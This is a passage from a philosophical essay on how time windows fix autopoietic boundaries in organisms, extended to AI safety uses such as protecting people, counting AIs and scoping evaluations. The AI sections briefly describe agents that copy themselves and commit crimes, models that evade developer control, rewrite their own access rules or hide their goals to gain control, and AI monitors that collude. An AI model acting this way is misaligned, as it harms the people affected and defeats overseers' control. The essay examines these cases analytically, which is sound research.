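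They also say that describing closure means abstracting it from physical time, because the processes do not all happen at once. This does not make closure depend on being described, since a heartbeat also takes place over time and happens whether or not anyone describes it.

### A second, a day and a lifetime

How much of an animal is new after a given time depends on how fast it replaces its parts. In *Carbon-to-ATP ratios across the kingdoms of life*, Fahimi, Amirian and colleagues (2026) divided measured amounts of ATP by modelled rates of production and estimated that an ATP molecule in rat liver lasts about 1.25 seconds, equivalent to a half-life of 0.87 seconds. Phospholipids, the main lipids of membranes, have half-lives of 22 to 36 hours in rat liver, according to *Nonenzymatic Reactions above Phospholipid Surfaces of Biological Membranes* (2015). *The Chemical Reactivity of Membrane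 Lipids* (2024) gives an average half-life of 3 to 9 days for proteins in mouse liver and brain, but some proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus can have half-lives of more than a year. Hughes, Levchenko and colleagues (2015) found, in *No turnover in lens lipids for the entire human lifespan*, that the body never replaces the lipids in the centre of the human eye lens.

If a part has half-life *h* and the body replaces it at a steady rate, the share that is new after a window *T* is

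1 − 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>.

The figures below come from different animals. The last column covers two years, roughly the lifespan of a mouse or rat, except for the lens, where it covers a human life after the lens centre has formed.

| Part | New after a second | New after a day | New after a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP in liver | 55% | All | All |
| Phospholipids in liver | Under 0.001% | 37–53% | All |
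| Average protein in liver and brain | Under 0.001% | 7–21% | All |
| Slowest nuclear pore proteins | Almost none | Under 0.2% | Under 75% |
| Lipids in the centre of the lens | None | None | None |

Over one second, a liver cell has a small closed set of processes: some reactions make ATP, and others break it down into the raw material for more. But nearly all of the enzymes and the membrane existed before that second began. Under Maturana and Varela's rule about containers, these are reactions in a vessel they did not make, so the cell has no autopoietic boundary over that second.

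Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, describe a similar choice when they classify kinds of fragility by which aspects of a system belong to its definition from the outset and which fall apart without upkeep. An investigator who picks a one-second window in effect treats the membrane as part of the system's definition instead of as something that needs upkeep.

Over a day, whether a liver cell counts as producing its own membrane depends on how much of the membrane must be new. The cell is a borderline case if half must be new, and it fails if 90 per cent must be. If one new molecule is enough, it passes even over a second, because it has an enormous number of phospholipid molecules and is always making more. The window and the required share together set a single cutoff, the longest membrane half-life that counts as production. This cutoff equals the window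 when the required share is half, and is a little under a third of the window when the share is 90 per cent.

Over a lifetime, almost every part of the body counts as something the body produces. The centre of the lens is a harder case because the body makes it only early in life. A window that starts at conception includes its production, but one that runs from age 20 to 80 does not, although both may be long enough for every other part. This is a problem for the claim that any sufficiently long window will do. Montévil and Mossio could answer that parts that change slowly belong to the closed set only if the organism sustains them, as it sustains bone. The lens centre would then be outside the set, even though it bends the light a person uses to find food. Maturana and Varela's word "continuously" also supports excluding it.

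Excluding the lens centre leaves a small hole inside the body but does not move its outer edge. Excluding tooth enamel would move it, because enamel is on the surface. The cells that make enamel are gone by the time the tooth comes through the gum, and although minerals from saliva can harden it, the body cannot rebuild it. In an adult human, the boundary would therefore run underneath the enamel, a millimetre or two below the tooth's surface. A mouse's front teeth grow throughout its life, so their enamel would be inside the boundary, a difference that depends on the animal rather than the observer.

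### When the window is too long

Longer timescales also bring in other organisms. In one of Montévil and Mossio's examples, some members of a human group hunt and others cook. The hunters can do without the cooks for an afternoon but perhaps not for a season, so a long timescale seems to turn the group into one closed system. Montévil and Mossio avoid this result by requiring direct dependence for strict closure. Other processes come between the hunt and the maintenance of anyone's body, so the group has closure but not strict closure.

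Some organisms do depend on each other directly, and for these Montévil and Mossio propose a count. They start with a small volume *V* inside one of two cells that live together, and count the dependencies between constraints located in it, *K*(*V*). As *V* grows, *K* rises fastest when *V* comes to include the whole cell with its membrane, because the membrane takes part in a great many dependencies. *K* then rises much more slowly until *V* reaches the other cell. This sharp slowdown marks a boundary between the two cells, even though the largest closed set includes both.

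This method would help distinguish the two bacteria on the potato, which the production network alone could not do. But the investigator needs some idea of where the cells are before starting, and the count depends on the length of the time window. The method can still find the boundary between cells when the window is too long, but it may fail when the window is too short. Over a second, for example, very little production of constraints takes place anywhere, so there may be no peak to find.

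### Spores, dried tardigrades and red blood cells

When food runs out, *Bacillus subtilis* can form a spore, a tough, nearly dry capsule that holds its DNA and can stay dormant for years. Bich writes in *Biological Organization* (2024) that organisms cannot shut down their own processes, but names bacterial spores as an extreme, though only partial, exception. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long that live in moss, can shut down at least as fully. They can lose almost all their water, curl up and survive for years with no readily detectable metabolism.

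These cases are a problem for the argument that living things, unlike cars, disintegrate when they lose their organization. A dried tardigrade has stopped, or almost stopped, producing its own components, but its body keeps its shape and resumes production in water. The argument holds only for living things that are wet and warm enough to decay.

Suppose a tardigrade is active for a year, dry for five years, and then active again after rain. A one-month window during the dry period contains almost no production, so it gives no boundary. A six-year window gives a boundary at the animal's outer covering. Closure would appear in every window only if each window were longer than five years, which is longer than the animal's whole active life.

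Lengthening the window creates another problem. If it extends only into the past, a tardigrade that died yesterday counts as autopoietic just as a dried one that will revive does. If it extends into the future, whether the dried animal is autopoietic today depends on whether it rains. It seems best to say that the animal's present structure would let it resume production if it got wet, but being able to restart a network is not the same as running one. Anyone who accepts this description should also accept either that a living thing can be temporarily non-autopoietic or that the tardigrade stops living and starts again, though its covering stays in the same place either way.

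Mammalian red blood cells are active but do not rebuild themselves. A mature one makes ATP from glucose and pumps ions across its membrane, but it cannot make proteins because it has no nucleus or ribosomes. Over an hour, protein replacement barely distinguishes it from a liver cell, which replaces less than 1 per cent of its average protein in that time. After a month, the liver cell has replaced about 90 per cent or more, while the red cell has replaced none.

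The red blood cell is not self-producing on any timescale, and a longer timescale only makes this easier to see. Closure does not require self-sufficiency, as Bich points out in his work on functional boundaries. A liver cell can rely on the blood for glucose and still have closure because it makes its own enzymes. But the red cell lacks closure even by this standard, because it cannot make new enzymes to replace the ones it started with.

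The red cell is better understood as a component of the animal. Bone marrow makes it, and a human body replaces just under 1 per cent of its red cells each day. Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell usually has too small an effect to be a constraint on the whole organism, but a population of cells can be one. They also note that the same event can be replacement at one scale and repair at another. Replacing individual red cells repairs the population that carries the body's oxygen, and at the scale of that population the autopoietic boundary is the animal's.

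### Whether turnover rates fix the timescale

Nobody chooses how long a protein lasts. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make this point in *A Matter of Time* with a model of the cell as a system that fabricates and assembles its own parts, senses its surroundings and responds. They give each of five processes its own timescale, and write that these timescales reflect the different rates at which the organization maintains itself and are not "external clock parameters". A living constraint works for a limited time, and other processes have to renew it before it fails. Gershenson and Heylighen had earlier argued that self-organization is a way of observing systems, so it is striking that Gershenson now finds the timescales in the system.

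Laboratory measurements support this. In *Proteome Dynamics in iPSC-Derived Human Dopaminergic Neurons* (2024), researchers fed labelled amino acids to human nerve cells and sampled them at five times over 120 hours. They used the rate at which the label appeared to calculate half-lives for 4,397 proteins. The median was 97 hours, and some half-lives were longer than 20 days, four times the length of the experiment. A longer experiment would give more precise values, but there is no reason to expect different ones. Rates also differ between systems that an observer might treat alike. *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors* reports a median half-life of 18.2 hours in the cells that give rise to mouse neurons and 27.9 hours in their human counterparts.

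A protein's half-life is a fact about the animal, but experimenters choose where to divide new proteins from old. For *Derailed protein turnover in the aging mammalian brain* (2024), researchers gave mice labelled food for three months at a time. Proteins that the mice renewed within those months took up the label and counted as new, while those that kept their original atoms counted as old. With a period of one month, some of the new proteins would have counted as old.

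A component's function might supply the dividing line. *Prediction of the Maximum Temperature for Life* (2015) points out that a snowball in a furnace is stable for microseconds, and defines a stable component as one whose half-life is longer than the time it needs to do its job in the cell. But this definition sets a separate timescale for each component, because components such as ATP and bone have very different jobs.

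The distribution of protein half-lives could also single out a timescale if it had a gap. In the mouse ovary it peaks at about 8 to 10 days, according to *The maintenance of oocytes in the mammalian ovary involves extreme protein longevity* (2024), and other organs are similar. The peak is the worst place for a cutoff, though it may look like the natural timescale, because a small shift there reclassifies the most proteins. A cutoff of 100 days is much safer in most organs, where fewer than 1 per cent of proteins have longer half-lives, but in the ovary more than 10 per cent do.

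The turnover rates therefore give a range of suitable windows. For a mouse or rat, the shortest should be long enough to renew the membranes as well as most proteins. Phosphatidylethanolamine in rat brain, one of the slower phospholipids on record, has a half-life of 19.5 days, so the animal needs about 65 days to replace 90 per cent of it. Requiring only half would shorten this to 19.5 days, and requiring 99 per cent would lengthen it to about 130. The longest window is the animal's life, around two years. Any of these requirements leaves a wide range of windows. They all put the adult animal's outer boundary in the same place, apart from the enamel on its back teeth, so the boundary passes the invariance test over that range. Windows of a second give no boundary, which is a reason to call them too short rather than treat them as a rival answer.

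The range is narrower for cells that divide. Many mammalian cells break down about half their phospholipid every one or two divisions, so a cell's life may end in division before it has replaced its original membrane. But growth also adds new lipid. A cell that doubles its membrane before dividing, while losing old lipids at that rate, ends up with a membrane that is 65 to 75 per cent new. A window of one cell cycle is therefore long enough if half the membrane must be new, but no window within the cell's life is long enough if 90 per cent must be.

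Rates also change with an organism's condition. A growing *E. coli* cell uses up its stock of ATP in about 0.3 seconds, but *Measuring and modeling energy and power consumption in living microbial cells* (2021) found that consumption was about 28 times slower once growth had stopped. At that rate, a stock of the same size would last over 8 seconds. An investigator therefore has to use rates for the cell's present state, because a window that suits a growing culture may be too short for a starving one.

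Development also limits the window, because it changes the network itself. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* separates the time in which a system runs under given rules from a slower time in which the rules change. The system is closed under fixed rules, and as the rules change it passes through a series of closures, each with its own boundary. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* similarly describes development as a spiral rather than a loop. Neither paper gives a timescale, and the heterogenetic theory's condition for closure includes no turnover rate. But they explain why a window can be too long even when the individual survives it. A caterpillar's network maintains the caterpillar's skin, but a few weeks later much of that network is gone and another maintains a butterfly. A window that covers both stages has no single boundary, so the upper limit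 for such an insect is closer to the length of one stage than to its lifespan.

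## Using autopoietic boundaries for AI systems

People who work on AI safety want boundaries for three purposes: to mark what an AI must not breach in people and other living things, to identify which system acted when an AI does harm, and to define what a safety test covers. A mouse's proteins decay at rates that don't depend on an observer, and those rates narrow the choice of timescale for drawing its boundary. The files and programs that make up an AI system hardly decay, so they give much less guidance about which timescale to use.

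### Boundaries an AI should not cross

The best-known proposal, in Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), began as a way to fix a problem in bargaining theory. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem start from a disagreement point, the payoff each side gets if talks fail. Critch points out that this payoff is rarely fixed, since someone who is threatened during a negotiation may go to the police instead of going home. The payoff is stable only if something protects it from what happens in the talks. Critch suggests that boundaries do this, and defines them as layers that physically or cognitively separate a living system from its environment in a way that is not entirely subjective. His examples include a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. He adds that whether AI causes human extinction depends on whether boundaries around bodies, minds, territories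 and cyberspace hold.

Only some of the boundaries on this list would count as autopoietic. A cell produces its membrane and a body produces its skin, but a family usually buys its fence, and a national border exists because people agreed on it. Critch does not cite Maturana and Varela. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Critch had overlooked "the whole autopoiesis field", and Critch replied that such ideas had not adequately reached fields like economics and game theory. Like autopoiesis, his proposal holds that living systems maintain boundaries, but it doesn't require them to produce those boundaries.

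David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, adopted the idea for a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, boundaries serve one of the plan's four hypotheses, which is roughly that people could specify features of the future that make human survival likely without first formalizing much of ethics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he mainly means the boundaries around humans, and to some degree those around animals and plants. He wants to use them to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that clean air and water would need separate rules.

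A simple ban on crossing boundaries would fail because an AI guardian enforcing it might stop a surgeon from cutting the skin of a patient who wants the operation. Davidad wanted to add protocols that let the patient consent, but did not yet know how to work out the mathematics.

Cancer causes the opposite problem because it grows inside the boundary. Under the plan in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, we probably could not tell an AI to prevent deaths from cancer, since doing so would conflict with preserving the boundary. Defining the boundary by autopoiesis does not solve this, because tumour cells make their own components from what the body supplies. The largest closed network therefore includes them, just as it included the bacterium that lived on its neighbour's sugar.

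A commenter on the exchange with davidad raises further questions, such as when a fetus gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates a boundary based on metabolism. By the autopoietic criterion, euthanasia ends the network that makes the body, but the criterion doesn't determine whether a patient may ask for it.

Davidad and others hope to locate boundaries statistically using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that shield the inside of a system from the outside. The December 2025 post *unsupervised agent discovery* considers using them to find agents in raw data and notes two obstacles: agents change, so no fixed set of measurements can form their boundary, and all real boundaries leak. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, which a stable blanket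 cannot capture. This is close to Maturana and Varela's reason for separating bacteria from cars, which is that bacteria produce their own parts. A vacuum flask would fail the same test because it doesn't make its own glass, even though it shields its contents very well.

*OpenLife* (2026) treats agents built on language models as a form of artificial life and draws on autopoiesis, citing Maturana and Varela, in its account of autonomy. It requires an autonomous agent to contribute to its own continued existence. This is much weaker than self-production, because an agent could qualify by earning the rent for its server without making any of its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that closure does not depend on what a system is made of, which does not rule out software. They also allow for weaker precursors of agency before closure is complete.

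### Which system acted

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Together they end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the models no longer exist. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen.

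Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is needed because a penalty deters an AI only if it falls on the one that misbehaved. Existing law does not sort AIs this way. California's SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but *How to Count AIs* points out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when a system runs as millions of instances.

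Philosophers face a similar question when they ask which entity would have a language model's beliefs or desires. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review four candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the architecture and weights define | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Hardware running the model | One conversation can move between data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
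| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A conversation can switch models partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over one another's context | It spreads one individual across several models |

Of these four, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, though they think two views based on personas are also strong. They argue that more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, because a model stores vectors as it processes text and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) uses 64,000 such connections to earlier positions.

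Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, adds model families, characters and the whole population of similar AIs to the candidates. He compares AIs to Pando, an aspen in Utah with about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system. One set of weights can support several characters, and developers could probably recreate a character by training a different model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* points out that trainers could also have Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation and reward them as a single player, so that they shared a context and a reward but no weights.

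These writers look for units with shared goals, psychological connections, characters or rewards, but none requires a unit to produce its own parts. Their proposals resemble autopoiesis mainly in that an individual can survive a change of material.

### What an evaluation covers

The system that acts usually includes both a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory, even though people often speak of evaluating a model. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests such combinations on 2,787 families of tasks to see whether they finish authorized work and refuse harmful actions. In all ten combinations tested, a plug-in that corrects the agent's reasoning increased the amount of authorized work completed. Testing the model without the plug-in would therefore not show how the whole system behaves.

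How models compare also depends on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences and values in contexts such as news, school and Reddit, and found no trait on which the models kept the same ranking in every context. Agreement between rankings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. When given no context, models wrote in a formal style much like the one they used for school, so leaving out the context did not give a neutral result.

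Security researchers draw a different kind of boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) identifies three places where an attacker might cross an agent's boundary: the network, the tools and session logs, and the file system. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines how people set an agent's limits, for example by switching a sandbox on or off. In Maturana and Varela's terms, these boundaries are allopoietic because people decide where to draw them.

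### Whether agency depends on a frame

Any of these uses may also require deciding whether something is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can decide this without first choosing a frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on a prior choice.

1. *An agent is an individual.* A person holding a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
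2. *It is the source of its actions.* Researchers can test for this with a causal model. DeepMind (2022), for instance, defined agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. But the test may find an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
3. *It has goals.* A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all is also optimal for a system that values every outcome equally. Some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
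4. *It adapts.* A program that follows a fixed table of responses changes its output when its input changes, but it never changes the table. Whether it adapts depends on which of these counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because all four of its conditions do. This is plausible but doesn't follow automatically. If a rock fails the second condition under every reasonable choice of variables, it isn't an agent in any reasonable frame, however much people disagree about its goals. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is available. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. If that principle worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

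Their frame differs from the one autopoiesis needs.

| | Frame for agency | Frame for autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Somebody supplies it | The criterion returns it |
| Parts | Causal variables | Kinds of component |
| Relation or standard | What counts as a goal, and as adapting | What counts as one process supporting another |
| Timescale | Not listed separately | Required |

The first row matters most because Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to define its own individuality, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have a boundary, which an observer may choose. The weaker requirement leaves out self-production, which was supposed to make that choice unnecessary. An observer may draw the edge of a thermostat in many places, as Maturana and Varela would expect of an allopoietic machine, but this is weak evidence about whether the boundaries of bacteria also depend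 on an observer. If a system does produce its own boundary, autopoiesis could supply the first part of the frame for agency, but someone would still have to choose the other three.

### An illustration: a language-model agent

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to maintain its software. This agent is invented, but its parts are typical:

- *weights*, the numbers that training fixed;
- *context*, the text the model is working from, with the vectors it has stored;
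- *stored memory*, notes in files that last from one session to the next;
- *tools*, such as a search program and a program that runs code;
- *operators*, the employees who assign its work;
- *a developer*, the company that trained the model.

We can treat files, text and stored vectors as the components of an AI system, and say that one process supports another only if it makes something the other uses. The boundary goes around the largest closed set, as in the earlier cases, and only the timescale differs.

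In a single session, an operator assigns a task and leaves. The model computes vectors from the text and uses them to choose the next token, from which it computes more vectors, forming a small closed loop. Running a tool is part of the loop because the model writes the command and then uses the output. The training that made the weights and the work of writing the tools are outside it because neither depends on anything in the session. Like the soap in Luisi's first experiments, the text mostly accumulates instead of decaying and having to be replaced.

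When the agent runs for months with memory, it writes notes, reads them in later sessions, corrects them and deletes old ones. It may also write small programs and reuse them. The network therefore produces and replaces its memory and some of its tools. A commenter on Kulveit's post describes a similar system, whose parts help create a self by leaving notes for future instances.

Over months, the operators also read the agent's reports and use them to write new tasks. Their writing then belongs to the closed set, although they do not. The boundary separates an operator from the operator's messages, much as it separated Luhmann's judge from the judge's rulings. Counting only what the agent writes would avoid this, but it would require deciding where the agent ends before applying the criterion.

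If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the loop can continue with the same notes, because the weights were never part of it. This is odd, since the weights largely determine what the agent does. The six-step key's exception for permanent components might allow the weights to count as part of the system. Replacing them would then change the system itself, perhaps enough to make it a different one.

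Over a longer period, a model may help build its replacement. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that language models already write code and training data for other language models, and thinks they come close to the autopoietic definition of life. If the developer trains the next model with this material, the network of processes finally includes the production of weights. But the developer's engineers also use the model's code when they write their own code for the training run. The closed set of processes therefore includes much of the developer's work, and its boundary lies around the training operation rather than around any model. If a chip designer also uses the models, the set expands to include chip design.

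| Item | One session | Months with memory | Cycle of successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not produced | Not produced | Produced, with the engineers' work |
| Context | Partly produced | Partly produced | Partly produced |
| Stored memory | May be written, but not yet reused | Produced and replaced | Produced, and perhaps used in training |
| Tools | Used, not produced | Some produced | More produced |
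| Operators | Outside | Their messages are inside | Their messages are inside |
| Developer | Outside | Outside | Its training work is inside |
| Network boundary | Around the model's computation and tool use | Also around notes and messages | Around the training operation, or wider |
| Physical boundary made by the network | None | None | None |

The first two network boundaries roughly correspond to a virtual instance and a thread, and the third to a model family plus its developer. The agent's boundary grows each time the time window does, whereas an adult mouse's outer edge stays nearly the same over any window from a few weeks to two years. The last row stays the same throughout. The network does not build a surface that holds it together in any of the three cases, so the agent has no autopoietic boundary under Maturana and Varela's rule about containers. Hintze makes the related point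 that language models occupy files on machines but, unlike cells, do not build that boundary themselves.

One could reply that software needs a different kind of boundary, such as control over access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that in many current agents the model, memory, tools and files share the same level of trust, so an agent might be able to rewrite the rules about its own access. Doing so would bring the agent a little closer to producing a boundary. But the operating system, which the agent did not make, would still have to enforce those rules.

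Hintze also built a miniature version of the successor cycle. A small language model outputs a string, which runs as a program and trains a new model on that same string. The new model then outputs the string again, which closes the loop without any engineers in it. The first string was 1,791 bytes long and produced a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze sampled 20 offspring strings in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies.

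The loop depends on software that Hintze calls "the box", which runs the programs, samples the models and confines each one to its own directory. He compares the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell. The comparison is fair for running and sampling, which work the same way for every model. But the box also supplies each model with a directory, whereas physics doesn't supply a cell with a membrane. The cycle also reproduces models without maintaining any of them. A mule, by contrast, maintains itself by replacing its cells every day but usually can't have offspring.

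Large models are much harder to rebuild in this way. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a child model from its own output. After about two days on one data-centre chip, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on benchmarks. A developer's data and computers remain a large part of any realistic cycle in which models produce their successors.

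### A person with gut microbes and a pacemaker

A human body should be an easier case because it makes its own tissues, but many people have a pacemaker, and everyone has gut bacteria. Some of these bacteria feed on gut mucus, and some make butyrate, a fatty acid that cells lining the colon burn for energy. A pacemaker senses the heartbeat and sends a pulse when the heart misses a beat. A surgeon has to replace it after some years, when its battery runs down.

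| What counts as support | Gut bacteria | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Producing something the other process uses | Inside | Outside |
| Producing or enabling | Inside | Inside |
| Mutual maintenance of constraints, as Bich proposes | Outside, if they only trade materials | Outside |

If only production counts toward membership in the network, the bacteria belong because they and the body feed each other, but the pacemaker doesn't because the body makes none of its parts. If enabling counts as well, the pacemaker belongs too, since its pulses keep the heart going and the heart's signals control its pulses. On Bich's account, the pacemaker controls the heart without being used up, but it stays outside the network because the body does not maintain it. The bacteria also stay outside unless they control processes in the body as well as supplying it.

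These differences would matter to an AI that had to respect the person's boundary. If the bacteria are part of the person, prescribing an antibiotic crosses the boundary and might need special permission. If the pacemaker is not part of the person, an AI could read its data or change its settings without crossing the boundary, as long as the heart kept beating properly. Switching it off would cross the boundary if the person depends on it, because the heart would stop, and the heart is inside the boundary on every row.

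The three relations thus give different boundaries, but these share a core that includes the heart, brain and liver. An AI that protected this core would avoid many of the worst physical harms. It could still lie to the person, read their private messages or take control of their money, none of which stops a body from producing itself. Protecting autonomy, which is Davidad's aim, therefore requires something that autopoiesis doesn't provide.

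### Fixing a convention or requiring invariance

One option is to choose a frame, publish it and apply it to everyone. Arbel and colleagues' solution to the counting problem is a convention of this kind. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Every official action would carry a digital certificate, so a court could tell which A-corp had acted without knowing how many copies or models took part. A victim could sue the A-corp and be compensated from its property.

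The law would create the boundary, but the boundary might also change what it encloses. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs that run an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others would waste the A-corp's resources. Over time, each A-corp should become more like a single agent. This prediction about incentives would fail if an AI hid its goals until it had gained control.

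The main drawback of a convention is that whoever chooses it may have an interest in the result. A developer could define the evaluated system as the model alone and leave out the memory where a dangerous habit develops. An operator could put a risky tool under another company's name. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so governments would have to enforce the rules. A convention can also become outdated, for instance if it assigns one identity to each model and agents then start to switch models mid-task.

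The alternative is to accept a boundary only if it stays the same across all reasonable frames. Kulveit similarly recommends that safety researchers check whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions about what counts as the individual AI. For example, a plan to have two AIs monitor each other may fail if they behave like parts of one system. Researchers can do this check without deciding which assumption is right.

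Requiring a boundary to stay the same across all reasonable frames makes it harder to choose one for convenience, but often no boundary passes. None does for the language-model agent, which doesn't help a court that needs to identify a defendant. For the person, the test ensures that the heart is protected but not necessarily the pacemaker, and an AI that wanted to do harm could look for whatever the test left out. Someone must also decide which frames count as reasonable, so the boundary still depends indirectly on a choice.

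The two drawbacks matter differently for the three purposes. To identify which system acted, people need one answer they can all use, even if another would have been equally good, so a convention is the better choice. For protecting people, invariance gives a sound minimum, but protecting only that minimum would be reckless. A law can also protect pacemakers and privacy and set rules for consent, without claiming that a person's metabolism produces any of these.

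An evaluation can use both methods. The evaluator first fixes the model, harness, tools and memory by convention, so that others know what was tested, and then varies them to see which findings hold. In *AgentBoundary*, the plug-in increased completion of authorized work in all ten combinations, so that finding is invariant over the range tested. It maintained or improved the blocking of hidden harm in only eight. A developer with an eleventh combination would have some reason to expect the first benefit, but would need to test for the second before relying on it.
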